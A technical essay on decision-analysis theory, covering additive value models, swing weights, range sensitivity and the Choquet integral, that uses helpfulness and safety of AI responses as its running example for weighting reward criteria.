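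The theorem also covers uniqueness. If v₁, …, vₙ and v′₁, …, v′ₙ both represent the ranking, then

v′ᵢ = αvᵢ + βᵢ for every i

where α is a positive number shared by all criteria and each criterion has its own constant βᵢ. In the construction above, α corresponds to the choice of a unit step and the constants to the choice of a zero on each criterion. Nothing else was left to choose. Debreu's version assumes continuity where the version by Krantz and his co-authors assumes solvability and the Archimedean condition. Wakker shows that the latter is the more general, but the uniqueness result is the same.

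The shared multiplier makes gaps comparable across criteria. In the example, raising helpfulness from 1 to 8 is worth three times as much as raising safety from 0 to 1. This ratio stays at 3 under every permitted change, because α cancels and the constants drop out of the differences. An analyst could not learn the ratio from separate comparisons on helpfulness and on safety alone.

The constants make it impossible to say whether a response is better on safety than on helpfulness. An additive model never needs this comparison, and its ranking doesn't depend on these constants or on the separate constants for each prompt. Models in which criteria interact may need it, and Timonin (2018) objects in *Choquet integral in decision analysis* that people who fit one such model, the Choquet integral, usually assume a shared scale with little justification.

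The measured gaps also depend on the decision to add. Bouyssou and Pirlot note that taking the exponential of an additive total gives a product that ranks the options identically. In the example, if v₂(0) = 0 and v₂(1) = 1, raising 2 to the power of the total gives a response with helpfulness x₁ a score of x₁ when its safety is 0 and 2x₁ when its safety is 1. The pair (8, 0) and (4, 1) still ties, at 8 each. But the value of helpfulness in this product is the raw signal, so the three doublings that were equal steps in the additive model now have sizes 1, 2 and 4. The ranking supports a logarithmic value function for helpfulness within an additive model, but it doesn't show that the rater feels each doubling as an equally large improvement.

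The theorem assumes that the rater can rank every combination of levels, even those that may not exist, such as a response with the highest accuracy and the lowest helpfulness. In *From local to global additive representation*, Chateauneuf and Wakker (1993) extended the results to certain incomplete sets of combinations, roughly those that form a single connected region. The rater also doesn't always need to supply a full ranking. In *Additive conjoint measurement with ordered categories*, Bouyssou and Marchant (2010) obtain an additive model with a similarly strong uniqueness result from options sorted into ordered categories, which is closer to how a policy team might label responses.

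### Swapping the weights

None of this determines wᵢ. The ranking fixes only the product wᵢuᵢ, up to α and βᵢ, so, as the first section showed, a stretched value function can offset a changed weight. Suppose an analyst reports weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. A second analyst multiplies u₁ by 7/3 and u₂ by 3/7 and reports 0.3 and 0.7. Here are two responses under both reports:

| | Response P | Response Q |
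|---|---|---|
| First analyst's values (u₁, u₂) | (0.9, 0) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.63 + 0 = 0.63 | 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42 |
| Second analyst's values (u₁, u₂) | (2.1, 0) | (0.7, 0.3) |
| Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.63 + 0 = 0.63 | 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42 |

The two analysts get the same contribution from each criterion, and therefore the same totals, although one gives helpfulness more than twice the weight of safety and the other does the reverse.

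In a sense, the shared multiplier α supplies the missing common scale, because equal gaps in v₁ and v₂ count equally for this rater. But on that scale every weight is 1. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility*, make the same observation about standard sequences, which produce matched functions that need no further weighting. To get weights that differ from 1, the analyst has to divide each vᵢ by some unit, and the overall preferences don't determine which unit to use.

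Bouyssou and Pirlot therefore call it a "common but critical mistake" to treat the additive model as a weighted average and ask people whether one criterion is more important than another. The sizes of a criterion's gaps already reflect any importance it has.

### Swing weights

A weight becomes meaningful once someone states which gap it refers to. The usual method is to choose a worst and a best level on each criterion and require uᵢ to be 0 at the worst and 1 at the best. Then

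wᵢ = vᵢ(best) − vᵢ(worst)

The analyst normally divides these numbers by their sum so that the weights add up to 1. Decision analysts call these swing weights, because each measures the value of swinging a criterion from its worst level to its best. Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, is a standard reference for methods that tie weights to ranges.

Return to the rater with logarithmic values, and let the safety range run from 0 to 1 throughout. If the pattern of indifferences continues up to a helpfulness of 64, the weights depend on the helpfulness range as follows:

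| Helpfulness range | Value of the helpfulness swing | Value of the safety swing | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 to 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 64 | 6 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

The rater's preferences are the same in every row. When the range widens from 1–8 to 1–64, the value u₁ of a response at level 4 falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and the larger weight offsets this drop.

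Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt give the general rule. If the new range on a criterion is worth T times the old one, and the criterion's old weight was w, its new weight is

w′ = Tw / (Tw + 1 − w)

Here T = 2, because T compares the ranges in value, and the value doubled even though the raw range grew ninefold, from 7 to 63. A weight of 0.75 therefore becomes 1.5/1.75, or 0.86. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives a simpler rule, the ratio of raw ranges, which is correct for linear value functions.

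Changing the range of a scale can change the weights even when the options and the person's preferences stay the same. In an example from Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, a tenant values a rent cut from $300 to $280 as much as a move from 15 miles to 5 miles from work. If the rent cut covers 10 of the 100 points on the rent scale and the move covers 50 of the 100 points on the distance scale, rent needs five times the weight of distance. If the distance scale instead runs only from 15 to 5 miles, the move covers all 100 points and rent needs ten times the weight.

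*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives starting weights of 2.0 for safety and 1.0 for helpfulness, but no such ranges. With ranges, the weights could mean that going from usable instructions for a crime to a harmless refusal is worth twice as much as going from a useless answer to an excellent one, which a rater can agree or disagree with.

Stating the ranges is enough to fix the weights only if the preferences have fixed the vᵢ, and a handful of comparisons often won't. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a ranking of six combinations, which can be relabelled as three levels of helpfulness and two of safety. From best to worst:

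- high and safe
- medium and safe
- high and unsafe
- low and safe
- medium and unsafe
- low and unsafe

Values of 3, 1 and 0 for high, medium and low helpfulness, with 3 for safe and 0.5 for unsafe, reproduce this order. Raising the value of medium helpfulness from 1 to 2 leaves the order unchanged, even though the new values cannot be obtained by multiplying all the old ones by the same number and adding a constant to each criterion's values.

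The swing weights are only partly determined too. Let the full helpfulness swing be worth 1, the step from low to medium m, and the safety swing s. The second response beats the third only if s > 1 − m, the fourth beats the fifth only if s > m, and the third beats the fourth only if s < 1. So s can be anything between 1/2 and 1, and the weight on helpfulness can be anything between 1/2 and 2/3. This range still shows that the helpfulness swing matters more to this rater than the safety swing.

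Exact ties can fix the value functions as tightly as the theorem allows, as the three indifferences at the start do for v₁ at four levels and v₂ at two. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies when finite sets of levels permit this. But exact ties are hard to collect. Bouyssou and Pirlot note that analysts seldom use standard sequences in practice, because people find indifference harder to judge than preference, the options are often imaginary, and an error in an early step carries over into later ones.

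### People rarely adjust their weights to the range

Asking people for the weights directly would be much easier, but it would work only if their answers changed with the range. Experiments since the 1970s have found that the answers mostly don't change enough.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had students weight the criteria for choosing an apartment and for siting a natural gas plant. The students then weighted them again after the range of one criterion changed, either the number of break-ins or the environmental damage. The researchers had told them to take ranges into account. Of 40 revised weights from 20 students, one was correct. Fewer than half moved in the right direction, and most of those moved too little.

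The required changes were small and the task was complicated, so the researchers tried a simpler one. Three cars differed in heaviness and in fuel economy, which was 10, 20 or 30 miles per gallon. The experimenter assigned values of 0, 50 and 100 to the fuel economies, and weights of 0.667 to fuel economy and 0.333 to heaviness. Then an invention doubled every car's mileage to 20, 40 and 60, again with values of 0, 50 and 100. In one group, 24 of 34 students said the weights should stay the same.

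That answer is wrong even if extra mileage is worth less at higher levels. Going from 20 to 30 was worth half the old range, so going from 20 to 40 must be worth more than half of it. Since 40 is halfway in value between 20 and 60, the new range must be worth more than the old one. If every extra mile per gallon is worth the same, the weight should rise to 0.8, which is the answer five students gave. Telling students that the weights had to change didn't help. In a second group, who were told this, two thirds of the 21 students who gave a usable new weight moved it in the wrong direction.

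Later researchers measured the shortfall with an index that is 1 when people adjust their weights fully and 0 when they don't adjust them at all. Monat collected the published results, including those of von Nitzsch and Weber, who introduced the index in 1993 and found values from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. They also report in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* that the bias was smaller when they inferred the weights by regression than when they asked people for ratios of importance.

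The wording of the question makes a large difference. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three methods, and Monat gives the index for each:

| What people judge | Range sensitivity index |
|---|---|
| How important each criterion is | 0.12 |
| How much each swing from worst to best matters | 0.62 |
| How much of one criterion makes up for another | 0.63 to 0.78 |

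This is roughly what the theory predicts, since a trade-off has a definite meaning in an additive model and importance without a range does not. But trade-off questions have their own bias. They gave the most important criterion more weight than the other two methods did.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that people have a plausible range in mind whenever they judge importance, and keep using it when the available options change. If so, they may be answering a different question rather than being careless. Beattie and Baron's six experiments of 1991, which Monat describes, fit this explanation. Range had no effect in five of them, but a substantial effect in the one where the scales were arbitrary and people couldn't relate them to anything they knew. A raw reward-model score is also an arbitrary scale to most people, but "safety" is not, so a policy team asked how important safety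 is will probably think of its own range of cases, not the reward model's range.

Whether the error changes a decision depends on the options. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students' weights led to a different best option than the correct weights did in only 3 of 40 cases. Monat constructs an example where the error does change the decision. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and compares three cars that cost between $15,900 and $16,100. Stretching that $200 difference over the full price scale gives the cheapest car a 10 on price, so it beats the most expensive one by 7.0 to 3.0, although it is worst or tied for worst on every other criterion. These two cars have opposite extreme scores on every criterion, so the cheaper one wins whenever the weight on price is above 0.5. Fully adjusting for the narrow range would reduce that weight to 0.179, but with an index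 of 0.62, the level found for swing questions, it falls only to 0.507 and the wrong car still wins.

Monat's remedy is to combine ordinary importance weights with a global scale, whose ends come from the buyer's experience instead of the options at hand. A fixed range keeps the weights from shifting every time a new option appears, and people may find it more natural. Monat also argues that swing weights on a global scale would correct for the range twice, but this doesn't follow from the additive model. On any scale, global or not, the correct weight is the value of going from one end to the other. An importance judgement will match it only if the person happened to have the same two ends in mind.

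## Two interacting criteria: how the Choquet integral fixes a common scale

In an additive model, the weights are not determined because the analyst can rescale each value function separately. But some raters' preferences don't fit an additive model, because how much they care about one criterion depends on how well a response does on the other. The point where such a rater's priorities switch matches a level of helpfulness to a level of safety, and the analyst can use that match to determine the weights.

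Grabisch and Labreuche (2004), in *Fuzzy measures and integrals in MCDA*, describe a simple case with two equally important criteria and four options. One option is bad on both criteria, two are good on only one, and one is good on both. An intolerant person finds the first three equally poor because each is bad on at least one criterion. A tolerant person finds the last three equally good because each is good on at least one. No additive model fits either person, because in an additive model improving one criterion adds the same amount whether the other is good or bad. For the intolerant person, the improvement matters only when the other criterion is good, and for the tolerant person, only when it is bad.

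### Capacities and the Choquet integral

A capacity ν gives a weight to every set of criteria, not only to single ones. The empty set has weight 0, the set of all criteria has weight 1, and adding a criterion to a set never lowers its weight. With two criteria, this leaves two numbers to find, ν({1}) and ν({2}), which are each between 0 and 1 but don't have to add up to 1.

Let f₁ and f₂ be the value functions, with no weight multiplied in. The Choquet integral counts the lower of an option's two values in full, since the option reaches that value on both criteria. It then adds the excess on the better criterion, multiplied by the capacity of that criterion:

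C = lower value + ν({better criterion}) × (higher value − lower value)

Written out, this gives two weighted sums:

- C = ν({1})f₁ + (1 − ν({1}))f₂ where f₁ ≥ f₂
- C = (1 − ν({2}))f₁ + ν({2})f₂ where f₂ ≥ f₁

If ν({1}) and ν({2}) are both 0, the excess never counts and C is the minimum of the two values. If both are 1, C is the maximum. If they add up to 1, the two lines are the same and C is an ordinary weighted sum.

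Suppose ν({1}) = 0.3 and ν({2}) = 0.2, with helpfulness as criterion 1 and safety as criterion 2. The total is 0.3f₁ + 0.7f₂ when helpfulness has the higher value, and 0.8f₁ + 0.2f₂ when safety does. The criterion with the lower value gets the larger weight. A response with values (4, 1) therefore scores 1.9, while a balanced response with values (2, 2) scores 2, despite having the smaller sum.

Criteria interact when ν({1}) + ν({2}) differs from 1. In the example the sum is 0.5, so the criteria complement each other and the rater wants both. A sum above 1 would make them partly redundant, and each criterion would get more weight when it has the higher score than when it has the lower one.

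### The apparent circularity

To use the formula, the analyst has to know which of f₁ and f₂ is higher. This seems to presuppose the common scale the analyst is looking for, specifically one for levels, where equal numbers mean the same on both criteria.

Adding 3 to every safety value does not change an additive ranking, but it can change a Choquet ranking. The two responses in the example then have values (4, 4) and (2, 5). They score 4 and 2.6, so the first response, which ranked lower before, now ranks higher.

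The difficulty is partly historical. Choquet published the mathematics in 1953. According to a review by Grabisch and Labreuche, researchers first applied it to decisions under uncertainty in the late 1980s, and to multiple criteria in the early 1990s. In a decision under uncertainty, the possible states of the world take the place of the criteria. If every outcome is a sum of money, it is easy to tell which state has the higher outcome. Timonin (2015), in *Axiomatization of the Choquet integral for 2-dimensional heterogeneous product sets*, points out that for someone choosing a car, the same comparison would be between its colour and its fuel consumption.

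Grabisch and Labreuche call it a very strong assumption that people can compare values on different criteria. Few drivers could say whether they prefer a consumption of 5 litres per 100 km to a top speed of 200 km/h. Bouyssou, Couceiro and colleagues, in *Using Choquet integral in Machine Learning*, explain that a value of 0.5 must mean the same thing on every criterion, for example that the criterion is half satisfied. They add that people who use the model in machine learning often fix the value functions in advance or combine the raw attributes without normalising them.

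One way to set a common scale is to ask the decision maker for it. Labreuche and Grabisch (2003), in *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales*, ask for a completely unacceptable level and a perfectly satisfactory level on each criterion. They assign these levels the values 0 and 1 and use further questions about strength of preference to set the values between them. The capacity value ν({1}) is the overall score of an option that is perfectly satisfactory on criterion 1 and completely unacceptable on criterion 2. The decision maker has to match only two pairs of levels across the criteria, but the capacity depends on those two matches being right.

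Often nobody asks whether the criteria share a common scale. Timonin's *Choquet integral in decision analysis* discusses a study that fitted the model to TripAdvisor hotel reviews, where guests give one to five stars for criteria such as price and location. The study assumed that a given number of stars means the same on every criterion. Timonin sees no real evidence that guests place "5 minutes from the train station" and "very clean" on one inner scale of satisfaction, though they may. The stars may only rank hotels within each criterion.

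### The trade-off rate jumps where the two values are equal

The analyst can avoid assuming a scale by tracking the trade-off rate, which here is the extra safety needed per unit of helpfulness lost, for a small loss. Let x₁ and x₂ be the raw helpfulness and safety signals. Suppose the rater's value functions are f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = x₂/2, with the capacity from the example. The analyst doesn't know the value functions or the capacity, and sees only which responses the rater prefers.

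A response at helpfulness 1 and safety 1 has values of 1 and 0.5. Losing 0.1 of helpfulness lowers the total by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and each extra unit of safety adds 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the rater needs about 0.086 extra units of safety to make up for the loss. At helpfulness 1 and safety 3, safety has the higher value, so the same loss lowers the total by 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and each extra unit of safety adds only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The rater then needs 0.8 extra units of safety.

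As the analyst raises the starting level of safety from 1 to 3, the answer stays at 0.086 until about 1.7, climbs to 0.8 by 2, and then stays there. The answer climbs because a loss of 0.1 can move a response from the region where one weighted sum applies to the region where the other does. The climb gets steeper as the loss shrinks, and in the limit the rate jumps at exactly 2. At helpfulness 2 the jump comes at safety 4, and at helpfulness 3 it comes at safety 6. These jumps lie on the line x₂ = 2x₁, where f₁ and f₂ are equal.

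The jumps also determine the weights. Write f₁′ and f₂′ for the slopes of the value functions, meaning how much value one more unit of each signal adds. A small loss on criterion 1 and a small gain on criterion 2 cancel when the trade-off rate is

(weight on criterion 1 × f₁′) / (weight on criterion 2 × f₂′)

Close to the curve of jumps, the rates on its two sides are therefore

- r = [ν({1}) / (1 − ν({1}))] × f₁′/f₂′ on the side where f₁ is higher
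- R = [(1 − ν({2})) / ν({2})] × f₁′/f₂′ on the side where f₂ is higher

The ratio f₁′/f₂′ is unknown, but the curve supplies it. Anyone moving along the curve keeps f₁(x₁) equal to f₂(x₂), so a small step dx₁ must come with a step dx₂ that adds the same value, and f₁′dx₁ = f₂′dx₂. The slope of the curve, s = dx₂/dx₁, is therefore f₁′/f₂′. Putting s into the two rates and solving gives

ν({1}) = r/(r + s) and ν({2}) = s/(s + R)

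In the example, s = 2, r = 2 × 0.3/0.7 = 6/7 and R = 2 × 0.8/0.2 = 8. The formulas return (6/7)/(20/7) = 0.3 and 2/10 = 0.2, the correct values.

The analyst can obtain r, R and s from preferences alone, and a monotone transformation of a reward signal doesn't affect the result. Suppose a developer cubes every helpfulness score. Near a score of 1, a unit of the new signal equals a third of an old unit, so the slope there falls from 2 to 2/3, and the two rates fall to 2/7 and 8/3. The formulas still give 0.3 and 0.2.

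The trade-off rate can also jump in an additive model, where the criteria don't interact. For example, the value function for safety might have a kink at 2, perhaps because the rater treats that level as a minimum standard. The jump would then occur at safety 2 for every level of helpfulness, so the jumps would lie on a horizontal line. In a Choquet model they must lie on a rising curve, because a higher level of helpfulness matches a higher level of safety. The analyst therefore has to locate the jump at several levels of helpfulness before taking it as a sign of interaction.

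### When there is no jump to see

The ratio of the two rates is

R/r = (1 − ν({1}))(1 − ν({2})) / (ν({1})ν({2}))

It is about 9.3 in the example and equals 1 exactly when ν({1}) + ν({2}) = 1, the additive case. The rate then doesn't jump, so the analyst has no curve and no s, and r/(r + s) can be any number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the rater always uses 0.3f₁ + 0.7f₂, with the same value functions as before. The trade-off rate is then 6/7 near every response. If the analyst guesses that levels match along the line x₂ = 2x₁, s is 2 and the weight on helpfulness is 0.3. If the analyst guesses that equal raw numbers match, s is 1 and the weight is 6/13, or about 0.46, which fits the rater's choices equally well.

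A rater's criteria can also interact without the data showing it. If all responses have helpfulness of at most 1 and safety of at least 3, they lie on one side of the line, the rate is 8 everywhere, and an additive model fits perfectly. Timonin (2016), in *Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets*, rules out such cases by assumption, noting that the capacity is no longer unique if the lowest value on one criterion is above the highest value on another. A company that discards unsafe responses before asking raters for comparisons could create this situation without noticing.

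### Timonin's two-criteria theorem

The argument so far assumes the Choquet model and uses slopes. Timonin (2015) starts only from a ranking of all combinations of levels on two criteria. He gives conditions under which some Choquet model fits the ranking, without requiring anyone to compare levels across the criteria beforehand.

Timonin's main condition uses triple cancellation, the rule about comparing gaps that holds throughout an additive model. In a Choquet model, the rule may fail for responses on opposite sides of the curve. But if f₁ is at least as high as f₂ at a response z, then every response with at least as much of criterion 1 as z and at most as much of criterion 2 is on the same side. A single weighted sum covers all these responses, so triple cancellation holds among them. If f₂ is at least as high as f₁ at z, the same is true of the responses with at most as much of criterion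 1 and at least as much of criterion 2. Timonin therefore requires that, for every z, triple cancellation hold within at least one of these two sets. This condition splits the responses into two regions, and the analyst can check it without knowing which value is higher.

Two further conditions make the regions fit together. The order of gaps on one criterion must be the same in both regions, and it must not change when the analyst uses ties to translate those gaps into gaps on the other criterion. Most of the remaining conditions resemble those of the additive theory. The ranking must be complete and transitive, both criteria must matter, and versions of restricted solvability and the Archimedean condition must hold. Timonin also assumes that there is always another level between any two, and that no two levels of a criterion are interchangeable in every combination. In place of independence,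 a weaker rule requires that a change that improves one response never makes another worse, though raising a criterion may sometimes make no difference, as with the minimum.

If the conditions hold, the analyst builds additive value functions in each region, for example with standard sequences. The analyst then chooses two reference responses on the border between the regions, such as (0, 0) and (1, 2) in the example, and gives both criteria the value 0 at the first and 1 at the second. Where helpfulness has the higher value, the safety swing from 0 to 2 is worth 7/3 times the helpfulness swing from 0 to 1, so the weight on helpfulness is 1/(1 + 7/3) = 0.3. Where safety has the higher value, the safety swing is worth 1/4 of the helpfulness swing, so the weight on safety is (1/4)/(1 + 1/4) = 0.2.

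These are swing weights, like those of the additive model. The difference is that the analyst no longer has to choose which swings to compare, because both reference responses must lie on the border. Any other two border responses would give the same weights, since the two value functions rise together along it. Timonin proves this by showing that the two weighted sums agree on the border. In the example

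0.3f₁ + 0.7f₂ = 0.8f₁ + 0.2f₂

and this holds only if f₁ = f₂. The same is true of any two different pairs of weights that each add up to 1.

The theorem has five cases, which differ in what the analyst may still do to the value functions.

| Capacity | Changes to the value functions that leave the ranking the same |
|---|---|
| ν({1}) + ν({2}) = 1 (additive) | One shared multiplier, and a separate constant for each criterion |
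| Both strictly between 0 and 1, sum not 1 (fully interacting) | One shared multiplier and one shared constant |
| ν({1}) is 0 or 1, ν({2}) strictly between (mixed) | One shared multiplier and constant where f₁ is below the highest f₂ and f₂ is above the lowest f₁; increasing rescalings elsewhere |
| ν({2}) is 0 or 1, ν({1}) strictly between (mixed) | The same, with the two criteria exchanged |
| Both 0 (minimum) or both 1 (maximum) | Increasing rescalings that keep equal values equal |

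In the fully interacting case, the two criteria share a common scale for both levels and gaps. An analyst can say that a response has a higher value on safety than on helpfulness, a comparison that is meaningless in an additive model.

A mixed case arises if ν({1}) = 0 and ν({2}) = 0.2. When helpfulness is higher than safety, only safety counts. When safety is higher, helpfulness has a weight of 0.8 and safety a weight of 0.2. Suppose that helpfulness is never below 2 but safety can be any value from 0 up. A response with a safety value below 2 then scores that value whatever its helpfulness, so the rater's choices show the order of these low safety levels but not the gaps between them. At higher levels of safety, trade-offs with helpfulness determine the gaps.

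With the minimum or the maximum, only one criterion counts at a time, so the gaps between levels have no measurable size. If a rater judges every response by its weaker criterion, the analyst can still learn that helpfulness 1 matches safety 2 and helpfulness 2 matches safety 4, but the model does not define whether the step from the first match to the second is large or small.

### Is the capacity unique in the additive case?

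Timonin introduces all five cases by stating that ν is "determined uniquely". In the additive case, this contradicts the freedom to swap weights, which he affirms in *Choquet integral in decision analysis*.

His proof shows how to reconcile the two statements. In an additive model, triple cancellation holds everywhere, so each region and the border between them contain every response. The analyst may then choose any two reference responses that differ in the right direction on both criteria, and the weights depend on that choice. For example, the additive rater from before has a total of 0.3x₁ + 0.35x₂ in the raw signals, and the analyst could choose (0, 0) as the first reference response.

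| Second reference response (helpfulness, safety) | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| (1, 1) | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| (2, 1) | 0.63 | 0.37 |

Each pair of weights is unique once someone has chosen the reference responses, but the rater's preferences give no reason to choose one row over another. The shared multiplier in the first case of the theorem likewise applies only while the capacity stays fixed. Timonin's more general theorem of 2016 makes this freedom explicit by allowing separate multipliers for criteria that don't interact and giving a formula for how the capacity changes with them. For two such criteria with weights w₁ and w₂, dividing the value functions by α₁ and α₂ changes the weight on the first to α₁w₁/(α₁w₁ + α₂w₂). Doubling the additive rater's safety values means α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 1/2, which changes the weight on helpfulness from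 0.3 to 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46, as in the second row.

### Which rankings the model can fit

Even with free value functions and a free capacity, the model cannot fit every ranking. Bouyssou and colleagues construct a counterexample with six levels on each criterion. The ranking violates the Thomsen condition among responses that combine the three lower levels of criterion 1 with the three higher levels of criterion 2, and again among those that combine the three higher levels of criterion 1 with the three lower levels of criterion 2.

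A single weighted sum can't produce a violation, so the curve would have to pass through both groups. In the first group, some low level of criterion 1 would need a higher value than some high level of criterion 2. In the second, some low level of criterion 2 would need a higher value than some high level of criterion 1. Value functions that rise with the level can't meet both requirements, so no Choquet model fits.

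Much larger sets of comparisons can be uninformative. Suppose that, of any two responses in a finite set, one is better on the first criterion and the other is better on the second. Bouyssou and colleagues prove that a Choquet model fits any ranking of such a set. Their construction always uses ν({1}) = ν({2}) = 1/3, so the analyst cannot use the ranking to refute the model or determine the capacity. This happens because each level occurs in only one response. To find a jump, the analyst needs the same levels in several combinations, such as helpfulness 1 with safety 1, 2 and 3.

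### Labreuche's route through overall scores

Labreuche (2011), in *Construction of a Choquet integral and the value functions*, also derives the common scale from interaction, but he supposes that the analyst knows an overall score U for every option, not only how the options rank. He constructs both the capacity and the value functions from U without assuming that levels are comparable across criteria, and shows that the value functions are unique up to an affine transformation.

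A year later, Labreuche (2012) gave axioms for the model in *An Axiomatization of the Choquet Integral and Its Utility Functions*, calling the main one Commensurability Through Interaction. Labreuche (2018), in *An axiomatization of the Choquet integral in the context of multiple criteria*, explains that when one criterion is held at a fixed level and a second varies, the importance of the first can take only one or two values. If it takes two, it changes at the level of the second criterion that matches the fixed level of the first. If it takes only one, whatever the levels of the criteria, the two criteria are independent.

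Importance here can be read as the rate at which U rises with the raw signal. In the running example, with helpfulness fixed at 1, U rises by 0.3 per unit of helpfulness while safety is below 2 and by 0.8 once safety is above 2. With safety fixed at 2, U rises by 0.1 per unit of safety while helpfulness is below 1 and by 0.35 once helpfulness is above 1. The slopes of the value functions cancel out of the ratios, which leaves two equations:

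- ν({1}) / (1 − ν({2})) = 0.3/0.8
- ν({2}) / (1 − ν({1})) = 0.1/0.35

Their only solution is 0.3 and 0.2. Without interaction, both ratios are 1 and both equations reduce to ν({1}) + ν({2}) = 1, which again leaves the individual weights undetermined.

This approach separates interaction from a kink more cleanly than the trade-off rate does, because a kink in the value function for safety changes what a unit of safety is worth but not the rate at which U rises with helpfulness. However, it requires the differences in U to be meaningful. Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole responses could supply such differences for a given prompt, if the logistic form is right. Error-free choices give only a ranking, in which case the analyst needs something like Timonin's theorem.

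### What it means for two levels to match

Even if the matches are unique, their meaning is open to question. In the example, helpfulness 1 is as good as safety 2, but a rater might reasonably object that these are different things and neither is as good as the other. Such statements are technically meaningful except in the additive case, because no permitted rescaling makes them false. But Timonin concedes that their substance is "not easy to grasp", and reports that some authors read them as equal levels of satisfaction.

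He replies with an analogy to a project manager whose workers do different jobs. Their kinds of progress differ, but the manager can compare them if the project has overall milestones and each worker has corresponding personal milestones. The analyst doesn't need to know the milestones beforehand, and can infer them from the manager's preferences over the state of the whole project.

In *Choquet integral in decision analysis*, Timonin adds evidence from psychology. Since the 1950s, experimenters have asked people to match sensations of different kinds, such as loudness and size. He also borrows a question from Daniel Kahneman about Julie, who learned to read at the age of four. How tall is a man who is as tall as Julie was precocious? People who know roughly when children learn to read and how much men's heights vary can answer, perhaps with 190 cm. Timonin grants that such knowledge isn't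 always available. The example also shows only that people can match levels when asked, not that their overall choices depend on such matches.

On a more modest reading, "helpfulness 1 matches safety 2" means that, for a response with helpfulness 1, the rater's trade-off rate changes when safety passes 2. In this example, it changes by a factor of about 9. An analyst can check this without asking anyone how satisfied they feel.

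The weights need one more assumption, that matching levels get the same number. Labreuche and Grabisch state it as the condition that an option with the same value on every criterion has that value as its total. Otherwise, the analyst could halve every safety value and double the weights on safety without changing any total. The weights would then be 0.3 and 1.4 where helpfulness is ahead, and 0.8 and 0.4 where safety is ahead. The Choquet integral excludes these weights because neither pair adds up to 1. Someone who denies that levels of helpfulness and safety can be equal may still accept the curve and the two trade-off rates, but has no reason to accept 0.3 and 0.2 as the weights.

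## More than two criteria: weights within and between groups

With two criteria, the rater's preferences determine the relative weights if and only if the criteria interact. With three or more, some pairs may interact while others don't, and then the preferences determine only some of the relative weights. For example, an analyst may be able to work out the weight of helpfulness relative to safety, but not the weight of style relative to either.

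### Möbius coefficients

A capacity on n criteria has 2ⁿ − 2 values to find, which is 6 for three criteria and 126 for seven. They are awkward to read, because ν({1,2}) includes whatever criteria 1 and 2 contribute separately. Möbius coefficients isolate what a set adds beyond its smaller subsets. For a single criterion, m({1}) = ν({1}). For a pair,

m({1,2}) = ν({1,2}) − ν({1}) − ν({2})

and for any set A

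m(A) = Σ (−1)^(|A| − |B|) ν(B), summed over all subsets B of A

where |A| is the number of criteria in A. Adding up the coefficients of all subsets of A gives back ν(A). The Choquet integral then becomes

C = Σ m(A) × (lowest value among the criteria in A), summed over all sets A

In the two-criteria example with ν({1}) = 0.3 and ν({2}) = 0.2, the pair has a coefficient of 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5, so C = 0.3f₁ + 0.2f₂ + 0.5 min(f₁, f₂). A response with values (4, 1) scores 1.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.9, as before. Coefficients can also be negative. For example, the maximum of two values is f₁ + f₂ − min(f₁, f₂), so the pair has a coefficient of −1.

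Now add style as criterion 3, and suppose a rater has m({1}) = 0.2, m({2}) = 0.1, m({1,2}) = 0.3 and m({3}) = 0.4, with all other coefficients 0:

C = 0.2f₁ + 0.1f₂ + 0.3 min(f₁, f₂) + 0.4f₃

This rater gives extra credit for being both helpful and safe, but values style the same whatever else the response does.

### Interaction groups and Timonin's general theorem

Two criteria interact if some set that contains both has a non-zero Möbius coefficient. An interaction group consists of a criterion and every other criterion linked to it by interactions, directly or through a chain. Here helpfulness and safety form one group and style forms another. If accuracy interacted with safety, it would join their group even if it did not interact with helpfulness. The analyst could then match a level of helpfulness to a level of safety, and that level of safety to a level of accuracy.

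Timonin's general theorem of 2016 starts from a ranking of all combinations of levels on any number of criteria. Most of its conditions are those of the two-criteria theorem, applied to each pair of criteria while the others are held fixed. The one new condition is that if the rater's trade-offs imply that, in some response, helpfulness has a higher value than safety and safety has a higher value than accuracy, they must not also imply that accuracy has a higher value than helpfulness.

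Timonin also assumes that every group has at least two points where all its value functions are equal, which can serve as 0 and 1 on the group's scale. It isn't enough for each pair of functions to have values in common. Suppose helpfulness and safety share only low values, while safety and accuracy share only high ones. The three may be linked through safety, but they are never all equal, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Timonin calls the assumption a simplification and says that work to remove it is in progress.

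If the conditions hold, some Choquet model fits the ranking, and an analyst can change that model only as follows. For each group, choose a positive multiplier α and a constant β, and replace every value function f in the group with (f − β)/α. Then replace the coefficient of each set B in that group with

m′(B) = α m(B) / D

where D is the sum of αν over all groups, using each group's own multiplier and its capacity. Dividing by D makes the new coefficients add up to 1. (Levels at which only one criterion ever counts allow further increasing rescalings, as they did with the minimum.)

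The Möbius form shows why the rule differs within and between groups. No set with a non-zero coefficient contains criteria from two groups, so the total is a sum of group totals, and each group behaves like a single criterion in an additive model. Within a group, stretching all the value functions together leaves the jumps in the rater's trade-off rate in place, but stretching only one would move them because it would change which levels match.

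If all criteria belong to one group, the capacity is unique, as Timonin showed for two interacting criteria. If every criterion forms its own group, the model is additive and the weights are free.

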